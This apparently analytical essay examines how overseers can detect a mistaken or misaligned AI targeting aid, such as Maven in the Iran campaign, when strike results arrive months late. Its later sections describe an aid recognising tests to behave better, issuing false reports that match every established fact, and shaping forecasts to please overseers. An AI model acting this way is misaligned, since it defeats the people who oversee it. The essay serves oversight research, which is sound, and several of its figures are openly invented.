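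If an overseer runs the test every morning, each run is another chance for a false alarm, so the true risk of one rises above 5%. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points to newer statistical methods that remain valid however often someone checks. They suit an overseer who wants to stop a very bad aid early and can't wait for a fixed number of results.

### Applying the formula to the Iran campaign

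Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that the United States used Maven to conduct strikes "across the entire battle space, 13,000 targets in 38 days", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. If each target counts as one decision, *r* is about 342 a day. The Pentagon has not said how many results anyone checked on the ground or how long that took, so the calculation assumes a verification rate of 2% and a lag of 90 days. The error rates are also invented, and nobody has shown that Maven was wrong 10% of the time or that it was misaligned.

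150 / (342 × 0.02) + 90 = 22 + 90 = 112 days

By day 22, forces have carried out the last of the 150 strikes whose results the overseer needs. The result of that last strike arrives on day 112, 74 days after the campaign ended. By then the bad aid has made about 1,300 errors, 650 more than an acceptable one would have made. If forces had kept striking at the same pace, the bad aid would have made about 1,900 extra errors by day 112.

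| Change to the assumptions | Day of detection |
|---|---|
| None | 112 |
| Checkers verify 10% of strikes | 94 |
| Checkers verify every strike | 90 |
| Lag of 30 days | 52 |
| Lag of two years | 752 |

Verifying more strikes helps little here, because most of the wait is lag. Even an overseer who verified all 13,000 strikes would learn nothing until seven weeks after the war ended. With 2% verified, the overseer would catch the aid before the last strike only if the lag were under 16 days. A two-year lag is plausible, since the congressional study of Iraqi tank losses appeared more than two years after the 1991 ground attack.

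The share of strikes that checkers verify still matters when it is low enough. If they verified only 1%, the whole campaign would produce 130 results, which is fewer than the overseer needs, and waiting longer would not add any.

The formula adds the lag only once, which is reasonable if the aid's error rate stays the same. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies a related problem, in which an algorithm makes a long series of choices and learns the results late. It measures regret, which is how much worse the algorithm does than the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. Delay adds to the regret when the outcomes come from a steady random process, but multiplies it when an opponent can choose them. In the second case, the guaranteed limit on a typical algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and a delay of 99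 rounds makes that limit ten times as large.

An opponent can cause this damage by changing tactics just as the results of the last tactic come in. An enemy who switched to a different kind of decoy every 90 days would likewise leave an overseer with evidence only about the previous kind. The factor of ten applies to an algorithm's choices, not to an overseer's waiting time, so multiplying the 112 days by it would be wrong. But 112 days is probably too low against an enemy who adapts.

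### When checkers miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that the checkers are always right. Suppose instead that they catch only 40% of errors and wrongly report an error in 2% of sound strikes. These figures are also invented, but they are not too pessimistic for checkers who have to judge a strike from the rubble.

| Out of 1,000 checked strikes | Acceptable aid | Bad aid |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 50 | 100 |
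| Real errors that checkers catch | 20 | 40 |
| Sound strikes that they report as errors | 19 | 18 |
| Reported errors | 39 | 58 |

The real error rates are five percentage points apart, but the reported rates are only 1.9 points apart (3.9% and 5.8%). Using the reported rates in the sample-size formula raises *n* from 150 to about 740. Detection moves from day 112 to about day 198, and there would be about 3,400 extra errors by then.

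That date applies only if the campaign lasts much longer than it did. Forces would have to strike for 108 days to produce 740 checked results, and the 38-day campaign would produce only 260. An overseer who waited until day 128 for the last of the 260 would have slightly less than an even chance of catching the bad aid.

The visible gap equals the real gap multiplied by the difference between the share of errors that checkers catch and the false-alarm rate. In this case that is 0.38 × 5 points, or 1.9 points. The false-alarm rate is 2% in every row of the table except the first, where it is zero.

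| Share of errors caught | Visible gap (points) | Checked results needed | Day of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, with no false alarms | 5.0 | 150 | 112 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 740 | 198 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 2,360 | 435 |
| 2% | 0 | No number is enough | Never |

The overseer also has to know how accurate the checkers are. A reported error rate of 5.8% could equally come from a bad aid whose checkers wrongly flag 2% of sound strikes or an acceptable aid whose checkers wrongly flag 4%. More reports would not distinguish the two cases, so someone would have to test the checkers on strikes whose results are already certain.

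### When detection never comes

In the last row of that table, checkers report an error in 2% of strikes whether or not there was one. The overseer receives reports every day, but they contain no information about the aid. This could happen if checkers watched the same video that had misled the aid and, apart from a few random slips, always agreed with the aid. The gap can even be negative, as in the earlier decoy example, where the worse aid had the better record. A longer record there would have made the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

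Inspectors will also fail to detect a bad aid if its extra errors all occur at sites they don't check. Suppose half the strikes are against underground targets and half are against targets in the open. The bad aid is wrong 5% of the time in the open, the same as an acceptable aid, but 15% of the time underground, so its overall error rate is 10%. If inspectors visit only open sites, they will find an error rate of 5% however long they look.

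A few underground checks help, but detection is still slow if their results are combined with the rest. If one check in ten is underground, the combined error rate in the sample is 6%, and the overseer needs about 3,100 results to distinguish that from 5%, which would take until about day 546 at the assumed rate of checking. An overseer who counted the underground results separately, and held them to the same 5% standard, would need only 44 of them and could detect the problem by about day 154. No count of strike results would reveal the aid's mistakes about the sites it rejected, because of the selective labels problem.

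Banks and card companies face a similar wait, since they may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until weeks later. In the meantime, many of them monitor the inputs to their software for changes. Solozobov tested this method on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. The monitors detected every change in the mix of transactions, but they never detected new forms of fraud when the transactions looked the same. No monitor that sees only the inputs could have detected them, because the inputs had not changed.

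Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, produced the same failure in software that predicts from survey answers whether technology workers have sought treatment for a mental-health condition. In their simulation, people whose condition disrupts their work increasingly treat themselves. Of the workers the software marked as having sought treatment, the share who had actually done so fell from 78% to below 70%. Two kinds of input monitor raised no alarms, and a third raised occasional alarms unrelated to how bad the predictions had become.

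In targeting, an enemy might stop parking launchers beside sheds while ordinary trucks still park there. The drone video would look the same as before, but the label "launcher" would now usually be wrong. A misaligned aid may be even harder to catch by monitoring for changes, because if it has served the wrong goal since its first day, there is no change to detect.

### How many cases it takes to see a rare disaster

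An aid may perform well on average and still, rarely, recommend something terrible, such as a strike on a crowded shelter that the records list as an empty barracks. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 recommendations. The chance that *n* random checks all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. Dividing three by the rate gives approximately the same number of checks, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

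The overseer would have those 3,000 results around day 529, at about seven checks a day and a 90-day lag. The actual campaign would have included about 13 such disasters among its 13,000 strikes, with a 23% chance that at least one was among the 260 checked results. If checkers recognised only 40% of the disasters they examined, the overseer would need about 7,500 results.

By the same rule, if 260 random checks find no disasters, the overseer can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 1.2%. But a rate just under that limit would still mean about 150 disasters over 13,000 strikes.

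In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial way round these numbers. They estimate the probability that a model would give a harmful response to a query, rather than noting whether it does. The highest probability in a test rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could use a small test to forecast harmful behaviour among up to a thousand times as many queries.

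Developers could use this method to estimate how often an aid will recommend striking a site on the no-strike list, since anyone can see that mistake in the recommendation. It is of little use for an error that only ground truth reveals. A recommendation to strike the mislabelled shelter would look the same as one to strike a real barracks, so developers would not know which responses to count as harmful.

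### Why people may do worse than the formula

According to Breaking Defense, Stanley acknowledged that people and machines both make mistakes, and argued that they make fewer if each checks the other. For that to work, officers have to learn when to distrust the aid. The formula describes an overseer who keeps every result, weighs it correctly and acts on the day the evidence is sufficient. Experiments suggest that people fall well short of this when they don't learn the results promptly.

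In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. In the largest experiment, which had 420 participants, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly with great confidence, so the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table leaves out students who received only a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and shows how many of the rest the assistant talked out of the right answer.

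| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers became much warier of the bad assistant. Those who did not learn them followed it at least as often as the good one (48% compared with 38%), though the difference could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students were unsure about the fifth question, and the two assistants persuaded 90% and 89% of them.

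Students trusted the assistant from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it fail. In another experiment, 61% of students followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row, even though they were getting feedback. This was again on a question they were unsure about.

Students who noticed that the assistant was unreliable could not tell why. The researchers had told it to mislead the students, but on a seven-point scale these students rated honest error (5.7) and an instruction to mislead (5.9) as about equally likely explanations. An overseer deciding whether an aid is mistaken or misaligned faces a similar question and should not expect to answer it by intuition.

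The subjects were undergraduates answering quiz questions, not targeting officers, and some of the results are more encouraging. When the assistant contradicted them on the first question, before it had any track record, students without feedback accepted 88% of its true claims and only 54% of its false ones. They felt confident on these questions, so people who know a subject can probably catch some bad advice without waiting for results. The experiments compared immediate feedback with none and did not test late feedback. But if results take 90 days, everyone who works on a 38-day campaign gets no feedback during it, like the students who never learned the answers.

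When a bad result does arrive, people may correct the wrong thing. In a study funded by the US Office of Naval Research, *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had people command aircraft in a naval video game. The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants, who each played six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, players divided their aircraft between attack and defence, with advice from a separate AI for each. The defensive AI advised sending defenders immediately and together, but players scored best if they sent them late and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less.

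After a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one. They tended to leave the defence unchanged or change it in ways that did not help. Heavy losses made players more cautious, but mild ones had no reliable effect, which is worrying if a misaligned aid does its damage through many small failures.

This evidence is weaker than the students' results. The sample is small, and Parakh and Feigh inferred the best strategy from the scores rather than proving it. More importantly, no group received immediate feedback on each decision, so we can't tell from the study whether delay caused the misplaced corrections. If overseers do behave this way, one who replaces the wrong part of an aid on day 112 must wait another 112 days, on the same assumptions, to find out that the replacement didn't work.

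In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) worked out how fast a person could, in theory, learn which answer to choose for each combination of their own confidence and the AI's. They proved that learning generally takes longer when there are more combinations, but that the increase is smaller if the true odds rise steadily with both kinds of confidence. They call this property alignment, although it has nothing to do with the AI's goals.

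Their proofs assume full feedback, meaning that the person always learns the right answer, whatever they decided. This is reasonable for a trader, who can see what happened to a share without having bought it. They note that a lender learns nothing about a refused loan, and they leave that harder case to future work. Targeting fits the assumption even less well than lending does, because officers seldom learn what was at the sites they left alone and get reliable results for only some of the sites they struck. One of the data sets has four levels of human confidence and 13 levels of AI confidence, or 52 combinations. The 260 checked results from the campaign would provide only five results per combination if they were spread evenly.

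An experienced officer might still object that practice teaches people things no table records. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as firefighters, had long disagreed about such claims. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the situation contains reliable cues about what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

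Kahneman and Klein thought warfare could meet the first condition, since better moves improve the odds of success. Damage from the air rarely meets the second. A person can also be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one. They cite an earlier review that found expertise among people who interpret photographs and poor performance among intelligence analysts. The same officer might therefore be very good at recognising a launcher in a picture and no better than a novice at judging whether destroying it will reduce the number of launches.

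People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In one story, a doctor in the early twentieth century seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing hands in between, and so spread the disease to the patients in question. An officer who predicts that a target will look destroyed, and then chooses a bomb big enough to make sure of it, could become confident in the same way.

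### Whether a badly misaligned aid would fail conspicuously

Even an aid with a seriously wrong goal could go unnoticed for about three months, although an overseer would need fewer checked results to detect it. If an aid is wrong half the time, fewer than ten checked results are enough to distinguish it from one that is wrong 5% of the time. Forces would handle enough cases to supply those results in a day and a half, but the results would still arrive around day 91, because a higher error rate doesn't shorten the lag.

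The objection is strongest when people can see the failure without waiting for a check. An aid that sent aircraft against friendly troops would be withdrawn within a day. A strike on a school in a town full of witnesses also becomes known quickly. At Minab, an early Pentagon finding of a targeting error was public within 11 days. But that finding did not establish how often such errors occur or whether the aid's goal was at fault. Where witnesses are few, or nobody can connect a death with the software that proposed the target, the overseer may never learn of even a terrible failure.

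The degree to which an aid's goal differs from its users' goal is also a poor guide to how visible its failures will be. The misaligned aid that ranked trucks above tunnel entrances wasted five-sixths of what its strikes could have achieved, but its first reports looked excellent, so the failure was not conspicuous. Commanders who had never struck the tunnels would not know how many more launches they could have prevented.

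## Testing an aid on known answers and early results

An overseer who cannot wait three months for checked results can use a proxy signal, which is something observable early that is used in place of the outcome. The signals that most resemble outcomes come from staged cases with known answers, old campaigns that investigators later surveyed, and forecasts that prove right or wrong within days. A bad aid may fail these tests quickly, but a good score is harder to interpret because an aid can do well on the cases that someone can check and badly on the rest.

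### Planting real vehicles and decoys

On a test range, staff park real launchers, ordinary trucks and decoys, and somebody outside the development team keeps the list of which is which. Drones film the range as they would film enemy territory. The aid labels and ranks what it finds, and the overseer compares its output with the list, which gives the right answer for every case without delay. A few weeks of filming could supply the 150 results that would have taken 112 days in the Iran example, provided the vehicles, positions and weather vary. Filming one decoy 150 times would mostly show whether the aid recognises that decoy.

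The range should also contain wrecks, such as burnt launchers, shattered dummies and launchers with only a small entry hole. If damage analysts judge these without seeing the list, the overseer learns what share of errors the analysts catch and how often they raise false alarms. The calculated detection time depended heavily on both figures.

A recognition test will not expose a misaligned aid that ranks targets by the chance of a "destroyed" report, because the aid may still label every vehicle correctly. Staff need test cases in which the best target is not the one most likely to be reported destroyed. For example, they could place a truck in the open and a more valuable launcher in a tunnel mouth, give the aid correct facts about what each strike would achieve, and see which target it ranks first. If it keeps choosing the truck over many such pairs, missing facts are no longer a good explanation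 for its choices.

The US Army already runs exercises that could serve as planted tests. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the Scarlet Dragon series, in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven decision aid. The exercises begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets, and developers revise the software in a 90-day cycle. But the general in charge judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. To test the aid's judgement as well, organisers would have to add targets it should reject and count how often it picks them.

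The share of an aid's marks that are right depends on how common launchers are among the vehicles it sees. Suppose an aid finds 90% of launchers and wrongly marks 10% of other trucks as launchers. On a range with 100 launchers and 100 other trucks, 90 of its 100 marks are right. In a desert with 20 launchers among 2,000 similar trucks, it marks 18 launchers and 200 other trucks, so only about 8% of its marks are right, even though the aid is no worse than before. An overseer needs both rates separately and a rough estimate of how common launchers are where the aid will work.

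Once developers have trained the aid on a decoy, a good score on that decoy is weak evidence of how the aid will handle the next kind an enemy builds. If none of 60 planted decoys of one kind fools the aid, the rule of three puts its error rate on that kind below about 5%, with 95% confidence, but the test sets no limit on its error rate for a new kind. The people who build the decoys should therefore work separately from the developers and withhold some designs from them.

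### How accurate Maven's models have been

The public figures for Maven, from field use and tests, vary widely. The table draws on three sources: Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book; an interview Manson gave to The Wire China; and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from 2024.

| Place and time | Published figure |
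|---|---|
| Somalia, early use from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong |
| Philippines, before the war in Ukraine | Accuracy of 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Detection scores of 10% to 30%, rising after retraining |
| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60% of objects identified, against 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The Somali figure concerns false marks, while the 2024 figure concerns objects that Maven identified, and a model can improve on one measure by getting worse on the other. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for people. The 84% is only a partial baseline, because it comes from one set of tests. Maven's defenders also argue that the comparison with people is unfair, because software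 can search far more territory than analysts could and leave them to check what it finds.

The 2024 comparison appears to be the latest one made public. CSIS writes that Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has formal evaluation criteria and has accredited two models, one of them from Maven. The tests behind the accreditation may be thorough, but accreditation does not give an overseer a model's error rate in snow or against a new decoy. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the public still needed concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable.

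The models' scores fell most steeply when the terrain changed. Developers had trained them mostly on desert footage, but in the Philippines the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine the models failed in snow and could not recognise tanks. They also could not distinguish tanks whose turrets had blown off, so nobody could use the models for battle damage assessment. Scores began to recover after developers retrained the models on new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv. Retraining took time, and an armed force that enters a new region may hit many of its targets before the retrained model arrives.

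Later work at sea had the same problem. In 2023 the team began collecting images of Chinese ships, and in summer 2025 it showed General Caine a model that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. On a vessel with a single camera, even a drop of spray could interrupt the tracking. Probasco found a milder case, in which soldiers saw a model's errors themselves and so were able to notice that it did worse as the weather changed and work with developers to improve it.

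Some faults do not appear in an accuracy score. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the first models in Somalia assessed each still of a video separately. Objects that a model found in some stills but missed in others flickered on the screen, which distracted the analysts so much that they soon stopped using the models. A test that plants cases with known answers should therefore include the people who will use the aid, working at their normal pace.

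### When an aid can recognise a test

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls up. American regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Engineers had written the software to do this, and no AI was involved, but the case shows that a test can fail when the system being tested can recognise it.

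Research in 2025 and 2026 found that leading language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they appear to have recognised a test. There is no public evidence of this in a targeting aid. A simple vision model probably can't recognise a test, but it can still perform better on the test range than in the field if it has learned what the range looks like. An aid that includes a language model has more clues available, such as coordinates that match a known range, vehicles parked in neat rows, or files without the usual clutter.

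Before relying on a test, an overseer can check how easy it is to tell from real operations. Staff mix test files with files from real operations and train a simple program to separate the two. If the program succeeds, the aid might too, and staff should remove whatever distinguished the test files. Inserting planted cases into real work is better still, but somebody must be responsible for stopping each one before it becomes an order to fire.

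*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) summarises a 2024 theoretical model by Chen and colleagues in which a person gives an AI many tasks without revealing which are tests. If the AI has imperfect recall and there are enough tests, the person does as well as if they knew the AI's goals. A misaligned AI either eventually reveals itself or behaves well throughout to avoid detection. The result depends on the AI being unable to tell a test from a real task, so it does not apply to an aid that recognises the test range.

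### Replaying past campaigns

The overseer can test an aid by replaying cases from past wars. The overseer gives the aid the intelligence that officers had on a particular day, asks it to choose targets or estimate the damage from a strike, and compares its answer with what investigators later established. A replay includes real deception and confusion, which are hard to reproduce on a range. It can also test how the aid handles damage reports, since a good aid should doubt the claims from Formosa or the early count of Iraqi tanks.

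Few settled cases are available for testing an aid. NATO's review of strikes on tanks in Kosovo provides only 35 fairly firm answers, from the wrecks and decoys that investigators identified. If the overseer also scores the aid against the hits NATO accepted, an aid that shares NATO's mistakes will get credit for them.

Another problem is that a language model's training data may contain the answer, since histories, official reports and newspaper archives describe the famous cases in detail. A model shown the Japanese claims of October 1944 may judge them correctly only because it was trained on many accounts of what happened to the American fleet. Telling it to ignore those accounts does not reliably work, and letting it search the web makes the problem worse.

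The cleanest protection is to test the aid on cases whose true outcomes were published after the model's training ended, or were never published. The Iran war could supply some. Inspectors or intelligence staff may yet establish what particular strikes achieved, and an overseer who sets those results aside before anyone publishes them will have tests whose answers were not in the model's training data. These tests will not stay usable forever, because a newer model usually has a later training cutoff and its training data may include the answers. Maven's language models have already been changed once in 2026.

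For older wars, staff can change names, dates and map references, though a model may still recognise a well-known battle from its outline. They can also give the model only the place and date and ask for the outcome. If it answers correctly without any evidence, they should drop the case.

A more revealing check is to write a second version of each case with the decisive evidence reversed, so that the right answer changes too. In an invented result, the model judges 34 of 40 original claims correctly but only 15 of the 40 reversed ones. A model reasoning from the evidence should do about equally well on both, so this one is probably repeating the historical outcomes. Vision models need a simpler check of whether the test pictures were in their training data. Photographs of the Russian column near Kyiv, for example, would make a poor test for Maven.

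Even an unspoilt replay may be out of date. An aid that can identify the East German decoys of 1991 has not been tested on the ones Iran uses now, and the records of an old war lack data from the sensors that a modern aid depends on. The aid may also recognise the files as historical and treat them as a test.

### Scoring short-term forecasts

Forecasts test the aid on answers it cannot remember, because they do not exist yet. The overseer asks the aid for the probability that a specific event will happen by a set date, such as a radar transmitting in the three days after a strike on it. Staff record the forecast and the rule for settling it before the strike. Afterwards, someone decides what happened without using the aid's own detections.

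The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here are five invented forecasts.

| Radar | Forecast chance that it transmits | Did it transmit? | Squared difference |
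|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| B | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| C | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| D | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| E | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.99, which gives a score of about 0.20. The aid did slightly better than a forecaster who said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. Most of the aid's score comes from radar C, where it was confident but wrong.

The score also penalizes exaggeration. If a radar has a 70% chance of transmitting, an aid that forecasts 70% would score 0.21 on average, while one that forecasts 90% would score a worse 0.25. With the risks of error used earlier, an overseer would need about 130 independent forecasts of this kind to distinguish the two aids. A large campaign could produce that many in a few days.

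Warnings of enemy attacks suit this method because an attack is hard to miss. *Raven Sentry*, written by a participant, describes an AI warning system from the last years of the American war in Afghanistan, when troops were leaving and the coalition could no longer maintain its network of informants. But if an aid forecasts an attack and commanders reinforce the post, the enemy may stay away, and the forecast will count as wrong even though the advice was good. The overseer should therefore separately score forecasts of events that the aid's advice cannot influence.

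A misaligned aid might predict perfectly which radars will be back on the air and still recommend whichever targets photograph well. The overseer can learn more by comparing the aid's forecasts with its recommendations. The mistaken aid described earlier would forecast that striking the tunnel entrance prevents no launches, which is wrong but fits its ranking. If an aid forecasts that striking the tunnel would prevent six launches and striking the truck only one, but still puts the truck first, its ranking serves some goal other than preventing launches. This comparison works only if the forecasts are honest, and an aid that learned to please its overseer might adjust them to fit its ranking. Checking the forecasts against events makes that harder, at least for the targets that commanders strike.

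### What a fall in missile launches proves

The number of missiles an enemy fires seems to be a better signal than any of these, because it is close to what commanders care about and radar can count it the same day. During the spring campaign against Iran, launches fell steeply, and American officials took this as evidence that the strikes were destroying Iran's ability to fire. The Pentagon had wanted the 1991 Scud hunt judged the same way.

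A country may also fire fewer missiles by choice. Crews can keep launchers in tunnels while aircraft are overhead, and commanders can save missiles for a longer war or until the defenders run short of interceptors. The invented figures below show how either explanation can account for the same daily count.

| | Strikes destroyed most launchers | Iran held most launchers back |
|---|---|---|
| Working launchers on day 1 | 200 | 200 |
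| Launches on day 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Working launchers on day 14 | 20 | 160 |
| Launches on day 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Launches on day 15 if every launcher fires once | 20 | 160 |

An overseer who sees only the launch counts would rate the campaign, and the aid that chose its targets, the same in both columns. The pattern of launch points might help tell the two cases apart. If 20 launchers make ten launches a day between them, each fires every other day, so the same few areas should keep appearing on the radar plots. If 160 launchers take turns, each fires about once in 16 days, and the launches should come from many more places. Crews who move between shots would make this difference harder to see.

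Destruction alone is unlikely to explain the fall in launches, since many of Iran's launchers and missiles survived. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran adapted attacks on US bases in Middle East*, relaying New York Times reporting in August, described Iranian strikes as more skilled and better at evading air defences while American munitions stocks shrank. This shows that a launch count can miss a growing threat, because a few well-aimed missiles may do more harm than a large salvo that defenders shoot down. It does not show what Iranian commanders were thinking in March, since they also reopened blocked sites and built new missiles in the meantime.

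The strikes may be causing the enemy to hold back, as Haun argued about the armour that the Serbs hid in Kosovo, but that benefit lasts only while the strikes continue. An overseer who credits the aid with destroying launchers expects a benefit that would last after the campaign ends.

### When an early marker can replace an outcome

Medicine has a long experience of this problem, because researchers often want to judge a drug by a blood test or a heart tracing instead of waiting to see who dies. They call such a marker a surrogate outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict criterion for one. The marker must help to predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once a doctor knows a patient's marker, knowing which treatment the patient had adds nothing:

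P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is an example of a marker failing this criterion. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have many irregular heartbeats, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. CAST compared two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug, so the treatment was working in all of them as measured by the marker. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

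The irregular beats did predict death in untreated patients. The drugs suppressed the beats but also harmed the heart in another way that the marker did not reflect. Even a strong correlation between a marker and an outcome is therefore not enough to judge a new treatment by the marker alone, because the treatment can change one without changing the other in the usual direction.

In the earlier example of bunkers and buildings, a damage report of "destroyed" fails the criterion. After such a report, the chance that the strike achieved its purpose is 93% for an isolated bunker (0.42 / 0.45) but only 48% for a building in a town (0.38 / 0.80), so the overseer still needs to know which kind of target the aid chose. Launch counts fail for a similar reason if one aid's strikes destroy launchers and another's only drive them into tunnels.

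Prentice's criterion is difficult to use in war because checking it requires the true outcomes as well as the markers, under each treatment. An overseer could get some of the true outcomes from surveyed campaigns. But a new aid is in effect a new treatment, so a marker that worked for targets chosen by people might fail for targets chosen by software, just as a marker that suits one class of drug may mislead for another. The risk is greater if the aid's developers trained it on the marker.

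### Why matching known data is not enough

Tests that use planted cases, past campaigns or settled forecasts all compare an aid's answers with established facts. The economists Fudenberg and Liang studied what a misaligned AI can do while still agreeing with every established fact. In their medical example, a designer decides whom to treat and knows that a risky treatment would work for 40% of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment would work and −1 if it wouldn't, and treating nobody is worth 0. The designer gives the AI a further fact about each patient, asks how that fact relates to the need for treatment, and acts on the answer.

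The same arithmetic works for 100 suspicious sites. Suppose that 40 of them have fences, that the launchers are at exactly those 40 sites, and that only the aid has detected this pattern.

| | Truth | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers at the 40 fenced sites | 40 | 0 |
| Launchers at the 60 unfenced sites | 0 | 40 |
| Total launchers | 40 | 40 |
| Sites that commanders strike | 40 fenced | 60 unfenced |
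| Real value of those strikes | +40 | −60 |

The false report matches the known total and the known numbers of fenced and unfenced sites, so checking it against those figures doesn't show that it is false. It lists launchers at two-thirds of the 60 unfenced sites, which is enough to justify striking all of them. Without the aid, the commanders would have struck nothing and scored 0, because striking all 100 sites would score 40 − 60 = −20.

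The designer cannot detect the lie, so the remaining protection is to limit what the aid can influence. Fudenberg and Liang show that the best way is to give it facts that single out a small group of sites. If a fact separates just under 20 of the 100 sites from the rest, a misaligned aid can cause at most about 20 wrong strikes. It cannot get commanders to strike the other 80 or so, because they would do that only if at least half of those sites held launchers, which would require more than the 40 launchers known to exist. The same restriction means an aligned aid can help with only about 20 sites.

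How much to reveal depends on the chance that the aid is misaligned. The table gives the expected value per 100 sites, assuming that an aligned aid does as much good as it can and a misaligned aid does as much harm as it can.

| Chance that the aid is misaligned | Fact that splits the sites 40/60 | Fact that singles out about 20 | No extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +20 | +12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | +4 | 0 |
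| 60% | −20 | −4 | 0 |

Full access is best when the chance of misalignment is below one third, and no access is best when it is above one half. These thresholds assume that a wrong strike does as much harm as a right one does good. If it did ten times as much harm, even access for the small group would be worth the risk only when the chance of misalignment was below 1 in 11.

The model is deliberately pessimistic about the misaligned AI, which has the exact opposite goal to the designer's and knows the whole truth. The aid that favours trucks just has a different goal, and it does some good by accident. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that the designer knows how many sites hold launchers. The planners of 1991 had that number wrong for Iraq, and an overseer with only a rough total could accept an even wider range of false reports.

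It also leaves out any new evidence about the sites. If the false report were true, three unfenced sites picked at random would all turn out empty only about 3% of the time. Finding all three empty before the strikes would therefore give strong grounds to reject the report, although all the established data could not. The inspectors would have to choose sites from the group the aid had singled out and use evidence the aid did not supply. If nobody can get that evidence for any of the 60 sites, the overseer has only the total of 40 to go on, and the false report matches that total exactly.

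## Reviewing the advice before its results are known

An overseer who cannot get new evidence from any site can still examine the advice. Before a strike, reviewers can check the advice's sources, ask the aid again in different words, get a second opinion, read the aid's explanation or, with some models, measure what happens inside the software. These checks take minutes or hours instead of months, but most are better at exposing a mistaken aid than a misaligned one.

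### Tracing a recommendation to its sources

In an evidence review, a reviewer lists the claims that a recommendation depends on and finds the source and date of each. The reviewer then asks what evidence would have shown each claim to be wrong, and whether anyone looked for it. At Minab, where the reported causes point to a mistake rather than misalignment, the recommendation depended on an old database entry that listed the school as part of a military site. A playground is visible in a 2018 satellite image and would have shown a reviewer that the entry was wrong.

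Reviewers would have needed to look beyond the target's file to catch the error that led to the Iran school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Public sources also showed a school there.

Commanders apparently had a warning as well. CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that military databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Bloomberg's account of staff relying on Maven to flag old intelligence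 could still be right if the warnings appeared in a different program. A July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) says that the school was on lists of "verified targets", a label that would discourage anyone from checking how old the intelligence was.

Some targeting experts want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This check would be cheap and might have flagged the Minab target, but it wouldn't help much with sites that aren't on public maps.

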